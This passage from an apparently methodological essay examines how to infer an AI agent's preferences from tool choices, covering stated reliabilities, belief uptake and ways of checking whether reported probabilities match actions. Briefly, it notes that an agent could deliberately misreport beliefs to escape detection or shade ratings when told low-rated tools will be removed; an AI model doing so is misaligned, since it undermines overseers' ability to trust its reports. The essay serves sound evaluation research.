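An experimenter can test for uptake before using the choices to infer preferences. The table shows what each explanation predicts for three simple checks.

| Explanation | Asked how often the tool will work | Shown a long record | Told that the tool never works |
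|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Gives its own estimate | Follows the record | Still calls it |
| Inattention | Gives the stated rate, once the question points to it | Follows the record if it reads it | Still calls it |
| Firm prior | Gives a figure between its prior and the stated rate | Follows it slowly | Still calls it, but less often |
| Pull towards the tool | Gives the stated rate | Still leans towards the tool | Mostly stops, unless the pull is strong |

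The first check also measures uptake. If the agent answers 0.6 when told 0.3 and 0.9 when told 0.9, its estimate has risen by 0.3 while the stated rate rose by 0.6, so uptake is 0.5. The prior that fits both answers is 0.9. The experimenter should ask in a separate conversation, since the question could draw attention to a figure the agent would otherwise have ignored. Asking for the agent's own estimate of the next call's chance of success is better than asking what the listing says, which tests only whether the agent can read the listing. Even so, the model may repeat the stated figure without acting on it, and Bo and colleagues found that ratings and bets can point in opposite directions.

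A long track record avoids that difficulty because the experimenter only has to watch the choices. If the agent's prior is worth ten runs, a record of 90 raises uptake to 0.9. The length of the record may partly explain why Nakayashiki's models did so well with logs of 180 runs or more, while Bo and colleagues' models did badly with ten cases. But Bo and colleagues' models were also older, and the two studies used different names for the options.

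Partial uptake is easy to see when the stated reliability is extreme. Suppose the agent can call A or make no call, X is worth 1 and a call costs 0.2. If the agent is told that A never works and believes it, a call is worth −0.2, and at β = 10 it calls A about 12% of the time. If its prior is 0.9 and its uptake is 0.5, it still believes that A works 45% of the time, and it calls A 92% of the time. With full uptake and a pull of 0.1 towards A, it would call A 27% of the time. However, the agent may take the stated zero for a mistake, because a tool that never works is an odd thing to find in a list. A stated 5% is more believable and nearly as informative.

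Letting both tools deliver X is the check that best fits the rest of the design. The slopes then differ only if the uptakes differ. In the example with uptakes of 0.5 and 0.4, the slopes would be 5 for A and 4 for B, so B's uptake is 0.8 times A's. Dividing the apparent ratio of 0.96 by 0.8 gives the true ratio of 1.2. The experimenter doesn't have to question the model or estimate β, but has to assume that uptake stays the same when B goes back to delivering Y.

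When the correction is uncertain, the experimenter can calculate how large a difference in uptake would change the conclusion. For example, if the slopes suggest that Y is worth 1.2 times as much as X, the agent prefers Y as long as its uptake for A is more than 83% of its uptake for B.

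## Does stating a reliability change more than the belief?

Even if an agent believes every stated rate, the experiment could mislead unless the rates affect its choices only by changing how likely it thinks each tool is to work. If reading a rate also changes how much the agent cares about success, or how it chooses, the utilities inferred from the experiment may not apply when no rate is stated.

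### What else a number could change

A listing that mentions a 40% failure rate draws the agent's attention to failure. Suppose the agent normally assigns failure a utility of 0, but assigns it −1 after reading such a listing. Then, as in the earlier example where failure had negative utility, the slope for A rises from 10 to 20 and the slope for B rises from 12 to 22.

A model might also treat the stated rate as an instruction. An experimenter who adds success rates to a list of tools seems to care about success, so a model trained to follow its user's wishes may put more value on any successful call, whatever it delivers. If this adds 1 to the utility of both X and Y, the slopes are again 20 and 22. Choices between two tools can't distinguish this from a stronger aversion to failure, because they depend only on the difference in utility between success and failure. An option to make no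 call would help, since aversion to failure makes calling less attractive and a bonus for success makes it more attractive.

Finally, stating reliability as a number may prompt the model to calculate. If it calculates well, its choices become more consistent, which raises β and doesn't distort the ratio of the slopes. But the listings give a number for each tool's reliability and none for how good its outcome is. A model that works only with the numbers it has may treat X and Y as equally valuable.

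| Side effect of the stated rate | Slope for A | Slope for B | Apparent u_Y / u_X | Picks of A when both rates are 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Failure is worth −1 instead of 0 | 20 | 22 | 1.1 | 23% |
| Any success is worth 1 more | 20 | 22 | 1.1 | 23% |
| β doubles | 20 | 24 | 1.2 | 8% |
| The agent ignores the difference between X and Y | 10 | 10 | 1 | 50% |

Only the last side effect obscures whether the agent values X or Y more. The two that widen the difference in value between success and failure can still make a prediction wrong. For example, an agent that believes A's reliability is 0.9 and B's is 0.78 picks A 41% of the time if failure is worth 0, but 70% if failure is worth −1.

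There is some evidence that explicit odds change how models choose. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, 20 models faced the same gambles, presented either as stated odds or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Every frontier model came closer to maximising its expected payoff with stated odds. The difference was modest for most of the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. In the fitted choice model, the precision of DeepSeek's chat model on gains was 181 with stated odds and 11 with histories. Part of the difference may come from beliefs, because a short history is weaker evidence than a stated probability. Many models did choose more rationally when the history was longer.

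The nearest evidence for the instruction effect comes from auctions. If the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, a bidder who knows what the item is worth to them should bid exactly that, whatever their attitude to risk. According to *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models bid further below that value after reading that they would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. A risk-seeking version of the statement led Claude to bid far above the value. Both statements directly describe an attitude to risk, and a success rate doesn't, so the results show only that remarks about risk can change choices that shouldn't depend on it.

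### Diagnoses with and without a probability

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues gave patient descriptions to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning. The conditions were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it said whether it could make a decision and which diagnosis it would give if it had to choose one.

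The researchers then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. If the patient is ill with probability p, the expected costs are

diagnose illness: (1 − p) · c_FP

diagnose no illness: p · c_FN

defer: c_defer

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm, c_FN the cost of a missed illness and c_defer the cost of not deciding. Suppose both errors cost 1 and the model puts the patient's risk at 20%. Diagnosing no illness then has an expected cost of 0.2. A model that defers must find deferral cheaper than 0.2, and one that diagnoses no illness must find it dearer. The estimated probability stands in for the model's belief, and a logit model fits the costs to many such decisions.

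Next, they added a sentence to the decision prompt that gave the probability of illness. One version used a reference probability, which they treat as the truth, computed from patient data or from a network specified by clinicians. Another used the model's own estimate from the separate conversation. They fitted new costs to each set of decisions. The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one given those costs and the relevant probability.

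| Model | No probability supplied | True probability supplied | Own estimate supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% |

When given a probability, the models behaved much more like agents with a fixed set of costs. The one clear exception was GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, where consistency fell from 98.6% to 83.0% when the model was given the true probability and to 72.0% when it was given its own probability. The high baseline may not mean much, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time is easy to fit.

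The fitted costs also changed. Without a stated probability, several models deferred so often that their fitted cost of deferral was close to zero. When given one, they made more diagnoses, and their fitted cost of deferral rose relative to that of a false alarm. This happened even when the stated probability was the model's own estimate, which should have had no effect if the model was already acting on it.

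The direction of the change fits calculation better than the idea that a number simply makes risk more salient, since a model that gave more weight to mistakes would presumably defer more. Calculation fits especially well for GPT-5 with high reasoning and DeepSeek-R1, which became almost perfectly consistent. But the wording of the question may explain part of the change. The prompt asked whether the model could decide if the patient was *likely* to have the condition, and a model given "20%" can answer that without weighing any costs. Its fitted cost of deferral would then rise because the question had become easier, even if it gave mistakes the same weight as before.

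Asking the models what costs they used would not have helped. The general costs they stated for each condition accounted for 24.2% to 58.0% of their decisions, far fewer than the costs fitted to their choices did.

### Two predictions

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether they could predict how much giving a model the true probabilities would reduce its total loss. They first assumed that the probabilities change only the model's beliefs. For each model and condition, they kept the costs fitted to the original decisions, replaced the model's estimates with the true probabilities and computed the best decisions. They scored these decisions against the patients' actual conditions, using several benchmark cost functions, to get the predicted reduction. Then they compared it with the actual reduction when the model received the true probabilities.

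If the probability worked only through belief, larger predicted gains should go with larger actual gains. The correlation was −0.26.

In the second test, they also let the costs change, using costs fitted to the decisions the models made after receiving the probabilities. The correlation rose to 0.75. This shows that beliefs and costs together can describe the new behaviour afterwards, but they could not have been used to predict it, because the costs were fitted to those same decisions.

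The negative correlation is less certain than its p-value of 0.01 suggests. Four models and four conditions give only 16 sets of decisions, and scoring each under several cost functions adds points to the plot but no new behaviour. The prediction still failed badly, probably in part because the models almost always deferred at baseline. An agent with a near-zero deferral cost keeps deferring whatever the probabilities are, so the fitted costs predict little change, but the real models started to make diagnoses.

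Errors in the estimated beliefs could also have contributed. Random errors are an unlikely explanation, because adding noise that shifted the estimates by about 10% moved the baseline cost ratios by no more than 2.5%. Systematic errors are harder to exclude, because *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports that models' decisions reveal information about a diagnosis that their stated probabilities leave out.

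The predictions were better when the prompt stated costs than when it stated probabilities. When the prompt gave the cost of each error, the gains predicted from the change in costs alone correlated with the actual gains at 0.56. Using costs fitted after the prompt raised the correlation to 0.91, but this again relied on hindsight. The models usually moved towards the stated costs, though some stopped short, some overshot and a minority moved away. The fitted costs therefore help somewhat to predict the effect of changing what a model should care about, but not the effect of changing what it is told about the patient.

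### What this means for tool experiments

In a tool experiment, every listing in every cell includes a reliability rate. If merely seeing a number changes the agent's utilities, it changes them equally in every cell, and the slopes correctly describe an agent that sees rates. Yamin and colleagues compared decisions with a number to decisions without one, so their results instead cast doubt on applying utilities estimated from choices with stated rates to choices without them.

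The crossed design relied on that step when it recovered the agent's original belief about A, 0.9, by dividing ordinary log odds of 9 by a slope of 10. But if stating a rate lowers the utility of failure to −1, the slope in the experiment is 20. The analyst then divides 9 by 20 and concludes that the agent's original belief about A was 0.45.

The most useful idea to borrow is giving the model its own estimate. An experimenter could ask the agent in one conversation how often each tool will succeed, then state those same rates in another. Suppose the agent says 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, and acts on these beliefs. It picks A 86% of the time without stated rates and should do the same with them. If stating the rates also makes failure worth −1 to the agent, it will pick A 99% of the time. Whether the agent accepts the stated rates hardly matters, because it ends up with the same beliefs either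 way. However, the check depends on the agent reporting the beliefs it acts on, so a change in its choices could also mean that it had been acting on other beliefs.

It is hard to say whether the effect would be as large for tools. Medicine has strong norms about when to withhold judgment, and much of the change in the diagnosis study concerned deferral, which isn't possible when the agent must call one of two tools. But a tool's success rate describes one of the agent's options, so a high figure can look like a recommendation, whereas a patient's risk of illness is the same whatever the model decides. Stating a number might therefore have stronger side effects for tools than for diagnoses.

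### Payoffs that change beliefs

Changing the payoffs can also change the agent's beliefs. Raising the stakes, which earlier served to tell trust from a tool-specific pull, assumes that those beliefs stay the same. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this on six small Gemma and Qwen models. They asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, and averaged five answers. Then they gave the same evidence again, with a decision to make and the costs of getting it wrong. The costs are not evidence about the student, so the probability should have stayed the same. It moved by 10 to 27 percentage points after an allowance for sampling noise, depending on the model and the style of prompt.

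Fine-tuning the models to keep their original estimates cut this to between 2 and 12 points for those trained to answer directly. Larger models may need less of this fine-tuning. In the diagnosis study, the estimates of GPT-5 with high reasoning typically differed by 0.09 when the researchers repeated the question and by 0.11 when they added costs. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 0.10 and 0.22.

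Such a shift could reverse the conclusion drawn from a stakes test. Tripling the value of success should raise how often the earlier agent, which trusted A 10 percentage points more than B, picks A from 73% to 95%. But if the higher stakes also shrink that gap in trust to about 3 points, the rate stays at 73%, as it would for an agent with a tool-specific pull. Asking the agent for its beliefs again at the higher stakes would reveal the change, if it reports them accurately.

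### Errors that look like caution

A change in fitted costs may mean that the agent's preferences have changed, or only that it has stopped making a mistake. The diagnosis study can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows what the models' costs really were. Chu and Huang's partner-reliance benchmark can, because its prompts include the costs and an instruction to minimise the expected total. Averaged across task types, the seven models chose correctly in between 80.9% and 99.0% of their decisions.

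In one scenario, the agent has three jobs to complete and can delegate each to a partner or pay for a backup that never fails. By the last job, the partner has succeeded once at similar work, but a software change may have altered its performance since then. The correct chance of success is 73.5%. Failure costs 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18, less than the backup's fee of 3.50. An agent that allows for the software change but forgets the earlier success would put the chance of success at 67.2% and the expected cost of delegating at 3.94, so it would buy the backup. An analyst who assumed that the agent had the right probability would infer that it treats a failure as costing more than 13.2, even though it accepted the stated cost of 12 and chose the backup because it forgot the earlier success.

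The models made many apparently cautious choices like this. In 74 scenarios, they could pay to test one of two partners before the work began, and in 32 of these the best choice was not to test. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of the 32, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26 and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 needless tests would have had no expected benefit even if they were free, assuming the model made the best choices afterwards. In another case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce later costs by only 0.046.

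A preference for safety could explain this, but it fits Sonnet's other choices less well. In 15 scenarios, the best first move was slightly worse in the short term but revealed something useful about a partner. Sonnet made that move once. Seven of these scenarios had a matching version in which the best first move was an explicit audit. Sonnet chose the audit in all seven, but in the original versions it never chose the informative way of dividing the work. An agent that wanted to know its partners better should have done both. Sonnet may have recognised the value of information only when it was labelled as a test. Caution remains a possible explanation, since the less informative option was sometimes also safer for the immediate task.

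Chu and Huang gave the model exact probabilities in 24 scenarios. These described the partner's hidden condition, such as whether it was currently in a good state, so the model still had to work out what they implied for each action. The last two columns compare valid decisions that followed identical histories.

| Model | Scenarios fully correct without probabilities | With probabilities | Decisions corrected | New errors |
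|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 17 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 20 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 12 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

An exact probability can't make an accurate belief worse, so the new errors must have another source, such as a mistake in weighing the costs. Some may be due to chance, because each scenario ran only once per condition and only 28 of 396 comparable decisions changed between right and wrong. Qwen improved the most, but largely because it gave fewer invalid answers.

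A tool experiment could include trials of this kind as a control. The experimenter would replace X and Y with stated numbers of points, tell the agent to maximise its expected total and see how often it fails to. If the agent favours the more reliable tool even in these trials, then favouring it in the main experiment is weak evidence that the agent is really averse to failure. The agent may also disregard the points, as some models did with the stated costs of a diagnosis, but either way the experimenter learns how strongly an agent can favour the reliable tool without such an aversion.

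### Utilities for choices with stated rates

A defender of the method can reply that utilities measured with stated rates are good enough for settings that also state them. If a developer shows its agent a measured success rate for every tool, the relevant choices are the ones the agent makes when it sees such rates. The diagnosis study offers some support, since the fitted costs described the models best when the prompt included a probability.

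An experimenter could test this reply by estimating the utilities with rates of 30%, 60% and 90%, then using them to predict choices between newly named tools with rates of 45% and 75%. A harder test would change the form of the rate, say from "75%" to a log with 90 successes in 120 calls. If the predictions hold for percentages but fail for logs, the utilities depend on the format, and "settings that state a reliability" is too broad a description of where they apply.

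Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test on decisions about medical screening, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. They expressed the same decision rule as a probability threshold, as the costs of two errors or as the odds of a bet, then fitted their model to choices under two of these forms and predicted choices under the third. For the most capable models tested, the predictions almost perfectly separated the cases in which they would act from those in which they wouldn't. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to act when acting meant placing a bet.

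But all three forms contained explicit numbers, so success with them doesn't show that the results carry over to choices without numbers. To test this for tools, the experimenter would have to remove the stated rates and predict the agent's choices from the fitted utilities and the agent's own beliefs. In the running example, utilities from an experiment where stating the rates had no side effects predict that the agent picks A 86% of the time, while utilities from one where stating them had made failure worth −1 predict 99%. If an agent picked A 86% of the time without rates and 99% of the time with its own estimates stated, it would have different utilities in the two settings. The reply would then be right about choices made with stated rates but wouldn't help with choices made without them.

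## Can the model's own beliefs be measured instead?

If an experimenter worries that the agent may not believe a stated success rate, or that stating one will have side effects, they can leave the rates out and ask the agent how likely each tool is to succeed. The tool listings then stay as they are in ordinary use, and the agent's answers replace the stated rates in the choice model. Bohren and colleagues similarly asked employers what scores they expected from each group. The method works only if the agent acts on the probabilities it reports.

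### From reported probabilities to utilities

The agent in the running example picks A 86% of the time, so its log odds are 1.8. Suppose that, in a separate conversation, it reports a 0.9 chance of success for A and 0.6 for B. With β = 10, X worth 1 and failure worth 0, the analyst solves

0.9 − 0.6 · u_Y = 0.18

and gets the correct utility for Y, 1.2. If the agent reports 0.8 for B but still acts on 0.6, the same calculation gives 0.9, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the agent prefers X.

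| Reported for A | Reported for B | Inferred u_Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.17 |

Overstating both probabilities by 0.1 does little harm here because the two errors nearly cancel. Errors that affect one tool more than the other are more serious. If the report for A is right, the order of X and Y reverses once the report for B exceeds 0.72.

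An analyst who doesn't know β needs the agent's beliefs to vary from one request to another. For example, a search engine is more likely to find a famous paper than an obscure one, so the agent can report a probability for each request, and the analyst can use the slopes as in the crossed design. But the experimenter no longer controls the variation. If users care most about the full text of obscure papers, the utility of the full text rises as the chance of finding it falls.

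Random errors in the reports also flatten the slopes. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the two tools vary independently across requests, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its reports scatter around those beliefs with a standard deviation of 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. In a linear regression on the log odds, the slope for A shrinks to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 80% of its true size, and the slope for B shrinks to 50%. Slopes of 10 and 12 become 8 and 6, so Y seems to be worth 0.75 times as much as X instead of 1.2 times. Averaging four reports for B on each request would halve the scatter, raise B's slope to 9.6 and restore the correct ratio.

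The experimenter should also ask the agent about its beliefs in a conversation that doesn't include its choice of tool. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview had inflated confidence in answers they had already chosen. A model that can see it picked tool A might rate A more highly for the same reason.

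The model's reports need to match the beliefs it acts on, even when those beliefs are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* finds that every model it tested was overconfident about its own success, though most could predict it better than chance. If an agent overrates a tool and acts on that mistake, it should report the mistaken figure, because that figure explains its choices.

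### Bets against reported beliefs

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, act on their reported confidence. They asked each model how likely future events were, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Then they showed it the market's odds, gave it an imaginary $100 and told it to bet in line with its own estimate. A model should bet on an event if its estimate is higher than the market's.

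In a warm-up with a fair coin, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. On the real questions, no model's bets matched its reports more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their reports more than half the time.

Learning from the market doesn't explain the mismatch well. A model that reported 70% and then saw a market price of 45% might reasonably lower its estimate to 55%, but it should still bet on the event, only with a smaller amount. One of the two ways of measuring confidence contributed to the mismatch. It used the probability that the model would answer "T" when asked whether the event would happen, and a model that thinks an event is 60% likely may answer "T" almost every time. If the market price is 80%, that model should bet against the event, even though its measured confidence is close to 100%. But the mismatch also appeared when the models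 stated a probability in words.

The bets weren't random either. The models mostly kept to the same side when the researchers asked them to adopt a different attitude to risk. The betting prompt asked them to form an estimate first, so they may have bet on a new estimate that differed from the one they had reported. If so, they acted on a belief, but the analyst had recorded a different one. Comparing the reported figure with the estimate in the reasoning before each bet would show how often this happened.

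A well-calibrated model may not act consistently with the beliefs it reports. A model is well calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Across Pal and colleagues' experiments, the average rank correlation between calibration and consistency with actions was only 0.17, although seven models are too few to estimate it well. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap. The models it tested gave informative confidence estimates but kept answering when wrong answers carried a high penalty. They would have lost less by using those estimates to decide when to abstain.

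### Not calling is a bet too

Earlier examples gave "no call" a value of 0, which is right only if the agent can't get the outcome by itself. A model can often answer a question from memory. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu and colleagues therefore compare what a tool adds with how well the model does alone. A model that would be right 90% of the time without help can gain at most 10 percentage points from any tool. If p_0 is the agent's believed chance of getting X without a tool, the advantage of calling A is

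V_A − V_none = (p_A − p_0) · u_X − c_A

Whether the model declines to call then depends partly on how likely it thinks it is to succeed alone, so the analyst has to ask about p_0 as well as p_A. Suppose the model believes it has a 0.6 chance of success alone and a 0.9 chance with A, X is worth 1, and the call is free. At β = 10, the log odds of calling are 3. An analyst who knew p_A but treated "no call" as worth 0 would estimate the utility of X at only 0.33.

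Wu and colleagues asked each model, with no tool available, whether it needed help, but they treated a tool call as the sign that the model expected the tool to be useful. On 500 requests to describe an entity, Mistral 3.1 24B never searched and Llama 3.2 3B always did. By that measure, Mistral expected no benefit on any request, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. A habit from training explains these results at least as well, and it would enter the choice model as a tool-specific term. Asking both models how likely a search was to help would help distinguish these explanations.

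They also trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed help. These generally did better than the model's own reports. But the classifier's output may not be a better measure of the model's belief, because the training labels recorded whether the model actually needed help. The classifier may therefore extract information that the model doesn't use when it decides. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* raises the same general objection to reading beliefs from activations with classifiers trained on outside labels.

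### Why decline a search that is always right?

Pal and colleagues also gave their models 400 trivia questions, first without a tool, to measure the models' confidence in their answers, and then with a search tool. In the second prompt, they wrote that the tool gives "reliably correct answers" and told the model to search only if unsure. The models often answered without searching even when their reported confidence was close to zero.

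Suppose a model thinks it has a 5% chance of being right without searching and a 95% chance with searching. If a right answer is worth 1 and searching carries no penalty, the advantage of searching is 0.9. At β = 10, the model should decline to search only about once in 8,000 questions.

A false belief about the tool could explain more frequent refusals only if the model thought the search was less accurate than its own 5%. If the model disliked searching instead, the dislike would have to lower the value of a search by at least 0.9, almost as much as a right answer is worth. A milder false belief and a milder dislike could also explain the refusals together. The experiment can't rule this out because the researchers never asked the models how likely the search was to be right.

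The 5% may also not be the probability the model acted on. One of the confidence measures asked the model to judge an answer it had already written, but the model decides whether to search before it has committed to an answer. It may notice that an answer is poor only after producing it. Or it may have started answering out of habit, without considering whether it was unsure. In that case, its failure to search doesn't show that it distrusts the tool or dislikes calling it.

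The researchers sorted the questions into ten groups by reported confidence and checked whether models searched less as their confidence rose. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that they did so at every step. The correlation was positive but well below 1 for most models, and about zero for Mistral Small with stated confidence and Llama 3.1 8B with confidence read from token probabilities. A model that distrusted or disliked the search tool equally on every question would search less in every group, but it should still search most where its confidence is lowest. So neither attitude can easily explain a correlation near zero, unless it is so strong that the model almost never searches. More likely, those two models' reported confidence had little to do with their decisions to search.

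In a follow-up, the experimenter could ask each model how often the search will be right, drop the instruction about being unsure, and raise the stakes. A model that only dislikes searching should still search if the answer is valuable enough, but a model that believes the search is useless should not. The experimenter could also check the answers in which the models reported near-zero confidence. If many of them are right, the models had good reason not to search, and the confidence they reported was too low.

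### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder found much closer agreement between reports and decisions. They tested nine models on up to 500 cases in each of the three domains described earlier. For each case, they asked 16 separate questions about the same unknown fact, such as whether a particular player in the hidden-role game was the werewolf. Three asked for the likelihood as a number, a range or a verbal rating, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out.

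Their statistical model assumes that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers. For decision j, the log odds of acting are

a_j + b_j · ln(z / (1 − z))

where a_j and b_j are the same for every case. They estimated these constants on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from a model's probability judgments and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

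In the best models, the single numerical report captured over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other answers, which is the most useful result for an experimenter who wants to ask only one question per tool. The comparison counts only performance above chance, so if the inferred belief ranked 90% of pairs correctly, the single report would rank at least 86% correctly. In weaker models, the inferred belief predicted decisions less well, and the report was a poorer guide to that belief.

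Part of the disagreement with Pal and colleagues is probably because they tested older models. The strongest models Smolin and Wilder tested include GPT-5.6 Terra. The two studies also set different standards. Pal and colleagues count a bet on the wrong side of the market price as a mistake, but Smolin and Wilder's main test lets each decision have its own threshold, so a model can pass if its decisions follow its reports, even on a different scale.

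Estimating utilities accurately requires reported beliefs to have the right scale as well as the right order. Suppose an agent values X and Y equally and acts on beliefs of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, but exaggerates the gap by reporting 0.9 and 0.6. Its log odds of picking A are 1. An analyst who puts the reports into the formula gets a utility of 1.33 for Y, compared with 1 for X, and wrongly concludes that the agent prefers Y. If the agent always exaggerated in this way, its reports would still rank every case correctly.

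Smolin and Wilder also show why a report from a separate conversation can miss the belief behind a particular choice. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each round of reasoning. Differences between rounds typically accounted for about half the variation in a model's answers to the same case. An experimenter studying tool choice could similarly let the agent reason about a request, then copy the conversation and ask for the probabilities in one copy and the choice in the other. The report and the choice would then follow from the same reasoning, and neither could influence the other.

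### Testing a report without knowing the utilities

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* gives two conditions that an agent's reported belief must meet if the agent's decisions are based on it. The conditions require no assumption about which outcomes the agent prefers, and they apply to a broad class of roughly rational agents, including those described by the logit model.

The agent's reported probability must reflect everything it knows about the event that affects its decision. Among patients to whom a model assigns a 20% risk, those it diagnoses as ill should turn out to be ill no more often than the others. If they are ill more often, the model had information that its reported risk left out. As the reported probability rises, the agent's choices must also shift consistently towards the actions that are worth more if the event happens.

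The study tested four model set-ups on four medical tasks, with 200 cases in each. The reports failed the information test in all 16 combinations of set-up and task. To see how much the reports left out, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the report alone and then from the report and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5% to 6% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and the two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The second condition held more often. Choices clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine combinations, and only Llama on childhood fever clearly violated the condition.

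To find out whether each tool call would succeed, the experimenter has to run both tools on every request, including the one the agent didn't pick. Suppose that on 1,000 requests the agent reported a 0.9 chance of success for A and 0.6 for B. It picked B for 140 of them, and B worked on 105 (75%). On the other 860, B would have worked on 495 (58%). The reported 0.6 is right on average, but the agent seems to have some idea of which requests B can handle that it doesn't include in its report.

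However, a failed test doesn't always mean the report is at fault. The conditions assume that the agent's utilities depend only on its action and the outcome, not on the request. If users ask for full texts mainly in fields where full texts are easy to get, an agent that serves them well will pick B more often when B is likely to work, even if its reports are complete. The test can't distinguish this preference from hidden knowledge.

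Passing both tests shows only that some roughly rational agent with the reported belief could have made the same choices, not that this agent really holds that belief. For a single uncertain event, an agent that always exaggerated in the same way would pass, since its reports would still contain the same information in the same order. According to the paper, a sophisticated agent could also deliberately misreport and escape detection.

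Another check is to change the stated purpose of the question. The researchers asked the models for the same probabilities again, but said they would score the answers for accuracy. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question, but Llama's changed considerably more. Someone studying tool choice could ask an agent to rate its tools once neutrally and once after saying that the developer will remove any tool rated below 0.7. If the agent rated its usual tool higher the second time, it would seem to care about the consequences of its report.

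### Asking about a proxy

Economists usually encourage honest reports by paying people for accuracy. Tsakas shows that this fails when a person cares about the event. Suppose a woman gives her paralysed husband a 10% chance of recovery but values each dollar 81 times as much if he recovers. Under a standard payment rule, she would do best to report 90%. It is hard to offer a language model a credible payment, and the model may have other reasons to distort its answer, such as training to speak well of its developer's tools.

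Tsakas's solution is to ask about a proxy, something linked to the event but of no interest to the agent once it knows the outcome. In his example, the husband has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug in a trial and otherwise gets a placebo. The analyst asks the woman how likely he is to have received the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he received, so she has no incentive to distort her answers.

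For tool B, the proxy could be a backup server. Before each request, a fair coin decides whether the backup is on. The agent knows about the coin flip but not its result. Suppose the agent believes that B works 60% of the time without the backup and 90% of the time with it. The experimenter asks the agent how likely it is that the backup was on if the call worked, and if it failed. By Bayes' rule, the agent should answer 0.60 and 0.20.

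The analyst knows that the overall chance of the backup being on is 0.50. If q is the agent's overall probability that the call works, then

0.60 · q + 0.20 · (1 − q) = 0.50

which gives q = 0.75. The chance that the call works with the backup off is 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. Dividing this by 0.50, the chance that the backup is off, gives 0.60, the agent's belief about B as it normally runs. If the agent had said 0.8 when asked directly, the analyst would have put the utility of Y at 0.9, but the proxy gives the correct 1.2.

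This calculation rests on four assumptions. The agent must accept that the coin is fair, think that B is unchanged when the backup is off, and think that the backup makes some difference to B's success. It must also have no other reason to care whether the backup is on. This last assumption would fail if the backup cost the user money or returned older versions of papers. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where an analyst replaces an assumption that is hard to defend with one about a carefully chosen substitute.

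If changing the server is impractical, the proxy can be a piece of evidence that may be worthless. The experimenter could show the agent a note saying that B passed a check today, and explain that some notes come from a working monitor and others from a broken one that writes "passed" or "failed" at random. Tsakas points out that the announced probability must apply to notes with this particular message, so the experimenter should say that half of the notes reading "passed" came from working monitors. If the experimenter said only that half of all monitors work, the chance that a "passed" note came from a working one would depend on how reliable the agent thinks B is, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

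The method is also sensitive to small errors. If the agent answers 0.55 instead of 0.60 to the question about a successful call, the analyst's estimate of its belief about B rises from 0.60 to 0.77, and the inferred utility of Y falls to 0.93, which reverses the apparent preference. The experimenter would therefore have to average many answers. A backup that made more difference to B's success would also help.

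The agent also has to infer the state of the backup correctly from the result of a call, and the small models in Guo and colleagues' experiment responded far too weakly to a stated accuracy. Suppose the agent moves its log odds only half as far as Bayes' rule requires. It would answer 0.55 and 0.33, and the analyst would put its belief about B at 0.69. Tsakas suggests measuring this tendency on separate problems with known answers and correcting for it. In this example, squaring the odds in each answer before solving for the belief brings the estimate back to 0.60. The correction assumes that the agent underreacts equally to successes and failures, which may not be true of language models. Kumaran and colleagues found that their models gave much more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that supported it.

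## Can beliefs and preferences be inferred together from a sequence of actions?

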